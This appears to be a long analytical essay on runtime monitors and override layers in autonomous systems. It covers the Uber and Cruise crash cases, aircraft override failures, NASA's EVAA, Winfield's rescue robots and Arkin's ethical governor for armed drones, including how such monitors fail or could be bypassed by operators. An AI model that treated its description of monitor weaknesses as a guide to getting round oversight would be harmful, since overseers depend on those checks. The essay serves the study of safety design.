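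Uber later removed the suppression, let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and kept an object's track history when its classification changed. It also turned Volvo's protections back on and restored the second crew member. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but its tests were limited to 25 mph, so they do not show how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45 mph.

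### A harmful fallback in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

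Cruise explained the second movement in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after one. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs but that the software had stopped tracking her. No independent body has published a report on this accident as detailed as those on the other three cases.

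Pulling over is often a reasonable fallback. After a minor side impact, it can be safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where the car may cause another collision or block an ambulance. In this case, it was safe only if the software had classified the impact correctly and nobody was under the car.

After hitting a pedestrian and losing track of her, the car could not rule out that she was underneath it. Wan and colleagues' rule for situations that the sensors cannot tell apart would therefore have prevented the car from pulling over. Staying still carried some risk from traffic behind, but moving could have killed her.

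In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that the cars would stay stopped after a similar collision. The company estimated that without the change, a comparable accident could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state's regulator said the company had misrepresented information about its cars' safety. The regulator also said Cruise had not initially disclosed the second movement. Withholding such information makes it harder for others to discover that a fallback is unsafe.

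### What the accidents have in common

In each case, the software acted on a false estimate of the situation, although the vehicle had other data that could have corrected it.

| Case | False estimate | Data that contradicted it | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | The aircraft was close to a stall | Two units with normal readings | The computers no longer accept an unchecked average after a hold |
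| 737 MAX | The aircraft was close to a stall | The other angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS compares both sensors and cannot keep repeating its command |
| Uber, Tempe | The pedestrian would not cross the car's path | Her earlier positions | The software keeps her track history and brakes without delay |
| Cruise, San Francisco | The car had been hit on its side | A camera image of the woman's legs | The car remains stationary |

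In each of these cases, the override software misidentified the situation and, without crashing, carried out the response its designers had specified for the situation it had wrongly identified. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls this kind of error a silent failure, because the system keeps running and may appear confident while its picture of the world is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, but an obstruction lets its sensors confirm only 0.8 metres of clear space. If the robot relies on an out-of-date map, its controller may still accept the command to move. The paper argues that a runtime monitor should separately check whether the state estimate is reliable enough for the proposed action, and what the system will do if it is not.

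The accidents do not support a general rule that overrides should be stronger or weaker. The A330 and the 737 MAX would have been safer if their overrides had needed more evidence before acting, whereas Uber's car waited for confirmation when it should have braked. Uber added the delay to prevent nuisance activations, but it made a missed detection more harmful.

### What a verified Simplex design would have changed

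None of the four systems was a Simplex architecture with a proof covering the monitor, the switch and the fallback. Such a proof would have helped more in some of these cases than in others.

Formal verification would have helped most with the 737 MAX. If the model had included a single faulty sensor, no proof could have shown that MCAS was safe, because that fault could make MCAS repeatedly push the nose down in normal flight.

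The A330 came closer to a verified design. Airbus wrote its requirements in a formal language, and each computer had two channels that checked each other. The company told the ATSB that it had assumed the algorithm could handle any problem in a single unit. An attempt to prove this for every possible sequence of false readings, including patterns nobody had seen before, would have failed and could have exposed the problem of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Tests could not cover every sequence. The ATSB doubts that automated safety analysis would have found the flaw either, because such tools mostly examine failures that engineers already know about.

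A Simplex monitor in Uber's car would have had to act while the car could still stop, and Uber could not have relied on a distracted driver as a verified backup. The monitor would also have had to predict the pedestrian's path correctly, or else assume that any unidentified object near the road might move in front of the car. That assumption would probably have prevented this crash, but it would also have caused many of the unnecessary stops that Uber was trying to avoid.

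A proof might have done least to prevent the Cruise accident. Engineers could have proved that the pull-over manoeuvre avoided every obstacle in their model and still missed the danger, if the model left out a person under the car. To find it, they would have had to consider what might be true after a collision, when the car's sensors may be blocked or damaged and its last estimate of the scene may be wrong.

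## Override layers that encode values: NASA's Moral Compass, Winfield's robots and Arkin's governor

After a collision, a driverless car may be unable to follow all of its safety rules at once. It should leave the traffic lane, but it should also stay still in case someone is underneath. Proving that the software can follow each rule separately does not show which rule the car should break when they conflict. Designers have to decide that by comparing the harm from breaking each one, and some have built this comparison into the override.

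### Why NASA uses several monitors

NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is a form of runtime assurance for aircraft that uses a separate monitor for each hazard. The project also involved the FAA and the US Department of Defense, and Mark Skoog, who had worked on the F-16's ground collision system, led NASA's side. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), he explained that his team chose separate monitors because a single monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system. Pilots similarly handle one task at a time, such as checking the ground and then the traffic around them.

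Separate monitors can require opposite manoeuvres. In Skoog's example, one monitor has to turn the aircraft away from another aeroplane, while a second has to turn it towards that aeroplane to avoid rocks. EVAA settles such conflicts with a component called the Moral Compass. Each monitor estimates what will happen if it does not get control, and looks up that outcome's weight in a set of "rules of behavior". The Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest result.

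This last step should be easy to verify, because the software only has to find the largest number in a short list. The values are in the rules, which put human safety above property and property above the mission, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. EVAA may therefore sacrifice a drone to avoid a piloted aircraft. Skoog stressed that the architecture does not fix the weights. A regulator or another authority would supply them, and they could change during a flight. A delivery drone might load a city's rules on noise and privacy as it enters the city's airspace.

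### A conflict between four functions

Suppose a drone is carrying a parcel past a hillside, close to a no-fly zone, when a piloted aircraft approaches. The scores in the table are invented, but they follow NASA's ranking.

| Function | What happens if it does not get control | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Air collision avoidance | The drone hits the piloted aircraft | 100 |
| Ground collision avoidance | The drone hits the hill | 10 |
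| Geofence | The drone enters the no-fly zone | 3 |
| Waypoint following | The parcel arrives late | 1 |

At first no hazard is close, so the waypoint follower flies the drone. When the other aircraft comes too near, the air collision monitor's score rises to 100, and the monitor takes control and turns the drone towards the hill. Once the aircraft has passed, that score drops to zero. The ground collision monitor then has the highest score and pulls the drone up if there is still room. Otherwise the drone crashes, which under the rules is better than a mid-air collision.

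That crash might have been avoidable, because a climb might have cleared both the aircraft and the hill. Choosing the monitor with the highest score does not necessarily produce the best manoeuvre. EVAA's second version seems to deal with this problem. A diagram in Skoog's slides includes a step for selecting manoeuvres and a list of non-viable ones ordered by consequence. Software with that list could rule out the turn into the hill before choosing how to avoid the aircraft.

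The scoring rule also needs to specify whether probability counts. Suppose the drone is certain to hit the hill but has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the aircraft. If the scores measure only how bad each outcome would be, air collision avoidance still wins by 100 to 10. If each monitor multiplies its score by the probability, air collision avoidance loses by 0.1 to 10. In his slides, Skoog calls the method "risk-based decision making", which suggests that probability counts, but in the interview he described a comparison of consequences alone. The two versions could send the same drone in different directions, so a regulator would need to know which one it was approving.

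A fixed weight for each monitor would also be too crude. The slides label a mid-air collision as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. The ground-collision label is reasonable for a drone with no one aboard flying over empty land, but not for one above a crowded beach. The second version's design therefore includes a monitor for avoiding people and a map of risks on the ground.

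Skoog told Aviation Week that the latest version used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and restricted airspace. Reuse keeps the software small, and he believed his team could add a new weather monitor to the simulator in under four weeks. But the separate monitors are not necessarily independent, because an error in the shared code could disable several at once (a common-cause failure).

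Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe two additions that could limit the damage from some faults. An integrity manager checks the system's health and the consistency of its data. A second switch activates emergency functions, such as a forced landing, when the system's condition deteriorates, while the safety monitors keep working.

### What NASA's tests measured

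Flight tests of EVAA on a small drone began in May 2017. One test put a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone near the drone's route, so that waypoint following, ground collision avoidance and the geofence conflicted. Skoog's slides list this test as an accomplishment but do not give the number of runs or the clearances.

The team planned to fly the second version on the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped those flights, so the team tested the software on several types of aircraft in a simulator. NASA reports that the software avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far better than the standards then under consideration for small drones, and that its forced landings in rural and wilderness areas were at least as safe as those of a human pilot flying by line of sight. NASA's article gives no figures for either claim, and neither result measures how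 well the Moral Compass chose when monitors disagreed.

The software later flew on two Sikorsky helicopters. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team used it between March 2022 and October 2023 as middleware, the layer that connects other programs to the aircraft. They staged encounters between the helicopters to test route planning and collision avoidance. One of their lessons is that teams should run quickly written research software inside a certified, safety-critical wrapper, which is a form of runtime assurance.

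Some engineers would rather avoid such choices. Luuk van Dijk, the founder of the Swiss flight-control company Daedalean, told Flying magazine that no aircraft should have to decide whom to kill every time it lands. Good route planning can make these conflicts rare but cannot rule them out, because an engine may fail over a town. An aircraft with no ranking would then follow whichever monitor acted first.

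### Robots that rescue other robots

NASA's ranking can override the mission to protect people, but each monitor still deals with dangers the aircraft itself creates. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a layer that could also intervene when someone else was heading for danger. They used small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, named A after Isaac Asimov, had the ethical layer. Another, H, stood in for a human and drove towards a hole it could not detect.

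A's layer contained a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicted the result of each possible action for A and H. The paper illustrates the decision with danger scores from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
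| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If every action is equally safe for the human, A chooses one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the human. Here it turns right, which risks a collision but keeps the human out of the hole.

The real robots had more options. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to look ten seconds ahead for about 30 possible actions. A updated its decision every half second. The hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across.

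When A was alone, it always avoided the hole. When H was also present, A always drove into H's path and made H swerve away, although the paper does not give the number of runs. The team then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In the 33 runs that Winfield reports in his blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), A rescued one robot in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14.

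Robot A had enough time to save at least one robot, but it often started towards one and then turned towards the other. Winfield calls this dithering. It resembles the chatter between two controllers in a Simplex system and has a similar cause. Robot A made a new decision every half second without taking the previous one into account, so a tiny change in the scores could reverse its choice. Its successes depended partly on luck, because small differences in the robots' starting times and positions broke the tie between them.

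The team left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists should write it. But the omission affected the outcome, since A rescued neither robot in 42 per cent of the runs. A latch that kept A on its first rescue until that rescue succeeded or became impossible would probably have prevented many of these failures, without requiring a judgement about which robot mattered more.

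The experiments also gave A a lot of help. Cameras tracked every robot's position, the team gave A the hole's location, and a laptop ran the simulator because A's own computer was not powerful enough. The simulator assumed that H would continue in a straight line. The rescue worked because H's program steered it away from obstacles, whereas a person might stumble or push past the robot.

A's ethical layer could still prevent harm that a pure veto could not, because it could start an action that the robot would not otherwise have taken. Blocking A's commands would have left it standing still while H fell into the hole.

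Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had given real robots even limited moral principles, and they classed Arkin's work as simulation. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield describes his robot's ethics as consequentialist, meaning it judges actions by their results. Arkin started with the rules instead. Winfield thinks a robot that follows moral duties would be much harder to build, because a simulator can at least estimate results.

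### How the governor reaches a decision

Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype of the ethical governor at Georgia Tech in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within its limits. The software sits between the controller that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out.

Each time the controller proposes an action, Arkin's governor first turns data from sensors, maps and mission orders into logical assertions, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". Other software classifies each target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a measure of certainty, λ. The target counts as "discriminated" only if λ reaches a threshold τ that the operators set before the mission.

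The governor then checks its prohibitions. Each one contains a logical formula, and the rule against attacking cultural property reads

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. It keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term store, and changing them requires permission from two people. A separate store holds the mission-specific rules of engagement, which are a commander's instructions on when to use force.

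An attack that breaks no prohibition still needs a reason. At least one obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", has to be true. A component called the collateral damage estimator must then find an acceptable way to carry out the attack. The whole decision can be written as

permission = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ F_m) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ O_n) ∧ P

D means the target is discriminated, each F is a prohibition, each O is an obligation, and P means the estimator has succeeded. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". If the result is false, the drone continues its mission without firing, and the governor reports to the planning software and the operator which constraint was responsible.

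The governor therefore suppresses fire by default, but missing information can still lead to an attack. A prohibition blocks fire only if the evidence includes the relevant assertion. If the map leaves out a hospital, the governor has no assertion that a hospital is nearby, so the rule against attacking hospitals is not triggered. A more cautious design would require evidence that the area contained no hospital. It would follow Wan and colleagues' principle of permitting only what is safe in every situation the observations have not ruled out.

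### Choosing the weapon

The estimator can change the weapon and release position of a proposed attack as well as approve or reject it. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate that combines casualties with damage to buildings. If the estimate is still too high for a target of this importance, the estimator tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

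The designers made up the figures for the prototype. The table gives them for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Chance of success | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

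They also invented a five-point scale of military necessity. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 permits a low amount, and levels 3 and 4 permit a medium amount. Level 5 permits high collateral damage, so the scale cannot block an attack at that level, but the prohibitions still can.

The estimator finds the least harmful position for a given weapon, but it does not look for the least harmful weapon. It stops at the first one that causes an acceptable amount of damage. Suppose the bomb would put one civilian at risk and the target's level allows this. The estimator would choose the bomb without considering the missiles, whose radius of harm to civilians is a hundred times smaller. If each of four missiles independently had a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

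1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

The bomb is more likely to work, at 90 per cent. The search order always favours the bomb, so it builds in a moral and legal judgement that the difference is worth the risk to a civilian.

### Two simulated attacks

The team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft that carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The controller proposed an attack on every enemy target it had identified, so that the governor would have proposals to evaluate. All the targets had a military necessity of 2.

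In the first demonstration, the aircraft found a group of enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a kill zone, where the mission allowed attacks, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that the scenario re-enacts a real case from 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor's output matched the military's decision, but the designers already knew that decision when they set up the test.

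In the second demonstration, the aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack as a whole, and the order to attack convoys supplied the obligation. The estimator searched for a place to drop a GBU-12. It rejected positions that would damage the hospital because a prohibition forbade them, and positions that would damage the apartment building because the harm would be too great for level 2. It found a position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permitted the attack.

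The prototype's bomb damages buildings within 500 feet but can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away, so a strike that spares a building may still harm the people inside. The hospital was close to the convoy, yet only the taxi's occupants counted as potential deaths. The designers did not explain why nobody in the two buildings was counted.

Both demonstrations depended on information that a real aircraft might not have. The simulator supplied the positions of the cemetery, the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi, and the people identified as fighters were in fact fighters. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan acknowledged that accurate target discrimination was a major assumption of their research, though they believed that machines would eventually achieve it. The demonstrations showed that the software could apply its rules to correct inputs, but they did not measure its error rate when inputs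 were incorrect. Nor did they test whether software can reliably judge conditions such as whether someone is a combatant.

### The operator's override

Human operators can reverse the governor's decision, whether it permits or forbids firing. Arkin and colleagues define the final permission to fire as an exclusive OR of the governor's decision and the override, so switching the override on always reverses the decision.

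| Governor's decision | Override off | Override on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Cannot fire | Can fire |
| May fire | Can fire | Cannot fire |

One operator can stop an attack immediately from the console, but allowing a forbidden attack requires two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system lists each rule they would break, and they have to acknowledge every one. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to omit the option to allow forbidden attacks, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

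The exclusive OR is another reason to change the design. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator switches on the override to stop it. A moment later the convoy drives up to a hospital, and the governor changes its decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the formula reverses that decision too, and the weapon can fire unlawfully even though the operator used the override to stop the attack. The rule that two people must approve a forbidden attack could prevent this, but only if the software checked for their approval again whenever the governor's decision changed. A separate stop command that always blocks fire would be simpler and safer.

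### Who accepts responsibility

The governor is part of a larger architecture that includes a responsibility advisor. The advisor is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for war crimes committed by a fully autonomous weapon. Arkin and colleagues think designers can solve this problem by making people accept specific responsibilities before a mission.

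The advisor first checks the operator's identity, authorisation and date of training. The operator selects a mission, then reads and accepts each obligation that could lead the machine to use lethal force. The screen also shows related cases from the news. The operator then accepts any prohibitions that have changed since training and types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

In a small feasibility test, an experimenter played a new user preparing for two missions. One was the funeral, and the other came from a video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and were then told to kill the one who was wounded. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions for both. Arkin and colleagues had not yet established whether reading them makes operators more likely to obey the law. Operators who have clicked through the same screens many times may stop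 reading them.

### Comparing the governor with Simplex

Much of the governor corresponds to a Simplex architecture, but several of the properties that make Simplex trustworthy are missing.

| Simplex part | Counterpart in the governor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The armed aircraft and its surroundings | Nobody can undo a shot |
| Primary controller | The controller that proposes attacks | None |
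| Monitor | The evidence generator and the constraint checker | It relies on other software to identify people and places |
| Decision logic | The "lethality permitter", which passes or blocks the command | None |
| Backup controller | None: the aircraft holds fire and continues its mission | The primary controller stays in charge and can try again |
| Safe set | A list of prohibitions | Nobody has proved that the rules will still hold when the weapon lands |

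The last row matters because a bomb takes time to fall, about 30 seconds from 15,000 feet, ignoring air resistance. A taxi at 30 mph travels about 1,300 feet in that time, more than twice the radius within which the bomb damages buildings. A governor that checks only the taxi's present position would have the same flaw as a monitor that checks only whether a car has already hit a wall. The taxi in the demonstration was stationary, so the simulation did not test for this flaw.

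Letting the controller try again creates the risk that Wan and colleagues found in generators that retry. If the software wrongly classified a particular civilian as a combatant in 1 per cent of its observations, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 observations would be 63 per cent. The designers also suggest that when a target falls below the certainty threshold, the aircraft could manoeuvre to get a better view. A better view should help, but if the aircraft stops looking as soon as it is permitted to fire, each new observation is another chance to make a fatal mistake that no later observation can correct. The governor would need to combine all its observations of a person instead of acting on the first one that permits firing.

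The collateral damage estimator departs further from Simplex. A Simplex monitor is easier to verify than the primary controller partly because it has no performance goals. The estimator does have a performance goal, because it searches for an attack that is effective as well as lawful. It can also change the weapon and the release position, so the governor may order an attack that the controller never proposed. An error in the estimator can therefore create a bad command instead of just letting one through, as an error in an ordinary veto could. Engineers could reduce this risk by moving the search into the primary controller and having the governor only check the result.

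The governor's "obligations" are also weaker than their name suggests. Arkin and colleagues require an obligation for each attack because they think permission alone is not a sufficient reason to kill, and because the obligation links the attack to an order that somebody accepted in advance. In practice, an obligation is a second condition for permission, because the governor acts only when the controller proposes an attack. If the controller proposes nothing, a convoy can pass unharmed even when the orders require an attack.

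This makes the obligations safer than they sound, but the governor cannot enforce humanitarian duties either. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm treats that person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner, though it cannot make those forces come.

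## Whether the laws of war can be monitored like altitude

Before the governor can spare someone who has surrendered, other software has to recognise the surrender. Surrender is a legal predicate, a condition in the law of war that a person or machine must judge true or false in a given situation. The F-16's ground collision system also checks a condition, but a simple one. Some legal predicates are nearly that simple and others are far more complex, so the case for a veto over weapons is stronger for some rules than for others.

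| Predicate | What a machine can measure | What the measurement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The attack would harm a listed hospital | Distance from the aim point | Whether the list is correct and complete |
| The target displays a protective emblem | Shapes and colours in an image | Whether an unmarked building is protected too |
| The person is a combatant | Clothing, weapons and movement | What the person is doing, and why |
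| The person is surrendering | Raised hands or a white flag | What the person intends, and whether they have any way to signal it |
| The harm to civilians would be excessive | An estimate of deaths and damage | How much harm the military advantage justifies |

### Distances and emblems

Distance to a listed site is the closest of these to altitude. Let d be the distance from the aim point to the hospital, r the radius within which the weapon can do harm, and e an allowance for errors in the map and the weapon's aim. The attack spares the hospital if

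d − r − e ≥ 0

If d is 400 metres, r is 300 and e is 20, the margin is 80 metres. The rule has the same form as a minimum separation between two aircraft, and engineers could verify the software that applies it by ordinary methods.

The list is harder to verify. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, recounts the case in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that the databases for checking targets did not list the embassy at its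 current address. A monitor that relied on them would have measured the distance to the wrong building and allowed the attack. Terrain maps contain errors too, but they don't go out of date when an embassy moves.

Even a correct list leaves a difficult choice when a protected site is next to a military one. In early 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A buffer wide enough to protect such a school could put much of the base off limits, while a narrower one would make the children's safety depend on each weapon's accuracy.

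Emblems are a little harder to monitor than distances. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical units and transports. Their simple, standard shapes and strong colour are meant to be seen, so software can recognise them more easily than most things on a battlefield. But the law also protects unmarked hospitals, so the absence of an emblem is no reason to permit an attack. A hospital can also lose its protection, generally after a warning, if fighters use it to harm the enemy. A veto that ignored this exception would block a few lawful attacks but would not let through any unlawful ones.

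### Combatants and people who surrender

No shape or colour marks a combatant so reliably. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that contains much of the modern law on protecting civilians, protects them except while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. If the sensor data are the same either way, Wan and colleagues' inequality applies, and a monitor that rarely permits attacks on protected civilians must also refuse most attacks on legitimate targets.

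The governor's certainty threshold does not remove this difficulty. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of combatants and mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for combatants. In a trench where 19 out of 20 people are combatants, a person it labels a combatant has a 99.7 per cent chance of being one. In a market street where one person in 20 is a combatant, the chance is only 50 per cent. The classifier's error rates are the same in both places, but how certain the governor should be depends on the proportion of combatants among the people present, which the aircraft may not know. A radar altimeter does not need comparable information about its surroundings, since a reading of 500 feet means the same over a desert as over a town.

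The Protocol also forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at a US Navy drone, and the sailors watching its video understood that they were surrendering. In 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. A better sensor would have changed nothing, because the crew had recognised the signal and the problem was the lawyer's reading of the rule. Software programmed with that reading before the mission would have produced the same result every time.

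The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States is not a party to it, but the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. Neither document gives a numerical threshold for doubt. The governor uses one, τ, so whoever sets it before the mission also decides how much doubt the law allows.

### Excessive harm

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, separates an easy problem from a hard one in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012). The easy problem is to find the weapon and aim point that do the least harm, and software already helps with it. The hard problem is to decide whether the attack justifies any harm at all. The governor's collateral damage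 estimator works on the easy problem, but for the hard one it relies on the level of military necessity a person has assigned to the target.

More precise measurement would not settle whether a strike is proportionate. Two commanders could agree that a strike would kill three civilians and delay an enemy advance by a day, yet disagree about whether three deaths were excessive. Commanders have sometimes required higher-level approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. A monitor could enforce that limit, given a good estimate of who was in the building. But a strike below the limit might still be disproportionate if the target had little military value.

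### Arkin's case and the replies to it

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that machines may eventually make these judgements better than soldiers do, though he does not claim that software can already make all of them. His reasons are that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, does not feel fear or anger, and can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

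Soldiers also make honest mistakes. Cummings describes a 1994 case in which the pilots of two American F-15s over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors among the causes.

Comparing machines with people rather than with perfection is fair, but evidence that people do badly is not evidence that machines would do better. The survey is about misconduct, which a machine might avoid because it has no motive for it. The helicopters were misidentified, and software can make that mistake too.

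Sharkey doubts that sensors can tell combatants from civilians, and adds that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian to work from. The Protocol defines a civilian as a person outside certain military categories, and applying that definition in a village takes common sense. Machine vision has improved enormously since 2012, which weakens his doubts about sensors, but programmers still lack a usable definition. Arkin would answer that the governor holds fire when it is unsure. That is a good answer if the classifier's stated certainty stays accurate in unfamiliar scenes and if holding fire is safe, but neither is guaranteed.

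Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, would object even to a perfect classifier. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation every time someone applies them, and that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. No test result could refute this argument, because it does not depend on how accurate the machine is.

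Asaro's point about interpretation is strong for proportionality but much weaker for a marked ambulance, where there is usually little to interpret. His point about delegation concerns who decides to kill, so it does not count against a machine that only stops attacks a person has ordered. It does count against a governor on a fully autonomous weapon, because the governor's permission may be the last judgement before the weapon fires.

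### Certifying a weapon that has to recognise its target

Cummings thinks the debate about human control focuses on the wrong moment. A pilot who confirms a target within seconds, under stress and a heavy workload, exercises less judgement than the officials and lawyers who approved it days earlier. She proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. People would first certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. They would then certify that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than a person could in similar circumstances. She argues that if a weapon ever met this standard, there would be an obligation to use it. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

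Under this scheme, much depends on how uncertain the target is. A Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away, to within metres. It does this by comparing the scene with a stored digital map, without machine learning. Cummings considers such weapons more accurate than a pilot, although they will hit the wrong building if someone enters the wrong coordinates. In 2019 she judged machine vision far too unreliable for moving or unexpected targets. One of her examples was a program that misidentified a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they appeared in unusual poses.

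Newer models would probably do better with the bus. Her other objection, that engineers could not predict which scenes a learned recogniser would get wrong, is less dated. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby still considered a near-complete understanding of such components infeasible.

Certification would therefore depend heavily on tests. A recogniser must complete 299 representative trials without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent. Suppose that terrain, weather, light and clothing each come in five kinds. That makes 625 combinations, and showing this for each one separately would take about 187,000 trials.

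Testers also need to know the correct answer. They can check an altimeter against a hill whose height has been surveyed, but after a real strike the two sides may never agree on whether a dead man was a fighter.

Few accuracy figures for military systems are public, and they date quickly. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Current software may be much better, but a tank is much easier to recognise than a person's legal status.

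Evidence from 2026 covers supervision more than accuracy. In October the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

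Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But only long experience in service could show that the F-16's system rarely intervened without cause. A legal monitor would need the same kind of record, kept by people who check what happened after each decision. The Pentagon division that manages education on its responsible-AI guidelines was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

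### Where a second opinion comes from

If the targeting system misclassifies a farmer as a fighter, the governor will probably do the same, and so may a second classifier that uses the same camera and was trained on similar images.

A veto layer could draw on better sources than a camera, such as flight clearances, the positions of friendly units and the locations that hospitals and aid convoys report. These records also contain errors, but smoke and poor light do not cause them. In the 1994 shootdown, a controller aboard a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15 pilots, did not know. A record of that clearance would have contradicted the pilots' identification without a clearer view of the helicopters.

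Where a monitor cannot avoid machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking it with a simpler monitor, and so on until one is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. On a weapon, a learned recogniser might look for civilians while a verified program enforced a boundary, a time limit and a minimum distance from listed sites. If the recogniser failed, the verified program would still confine the mistake to the permitted area and time, but it could not protect a civilian within those limits.

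### Vetoing only the clearest cases

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose software that would do much less than the governor. In *AI in Weapons* (2018), they distinguish "maximally-just" AI, which would judge whether an attack is permissible overall, from "minimally-just" AI, which would only prevent attacks on clearly protected people and objects. For example, a missile that detected a red cross in its target area would break off its attack. A person would still choose the target, and the software would add one more chance to catch a mistake.

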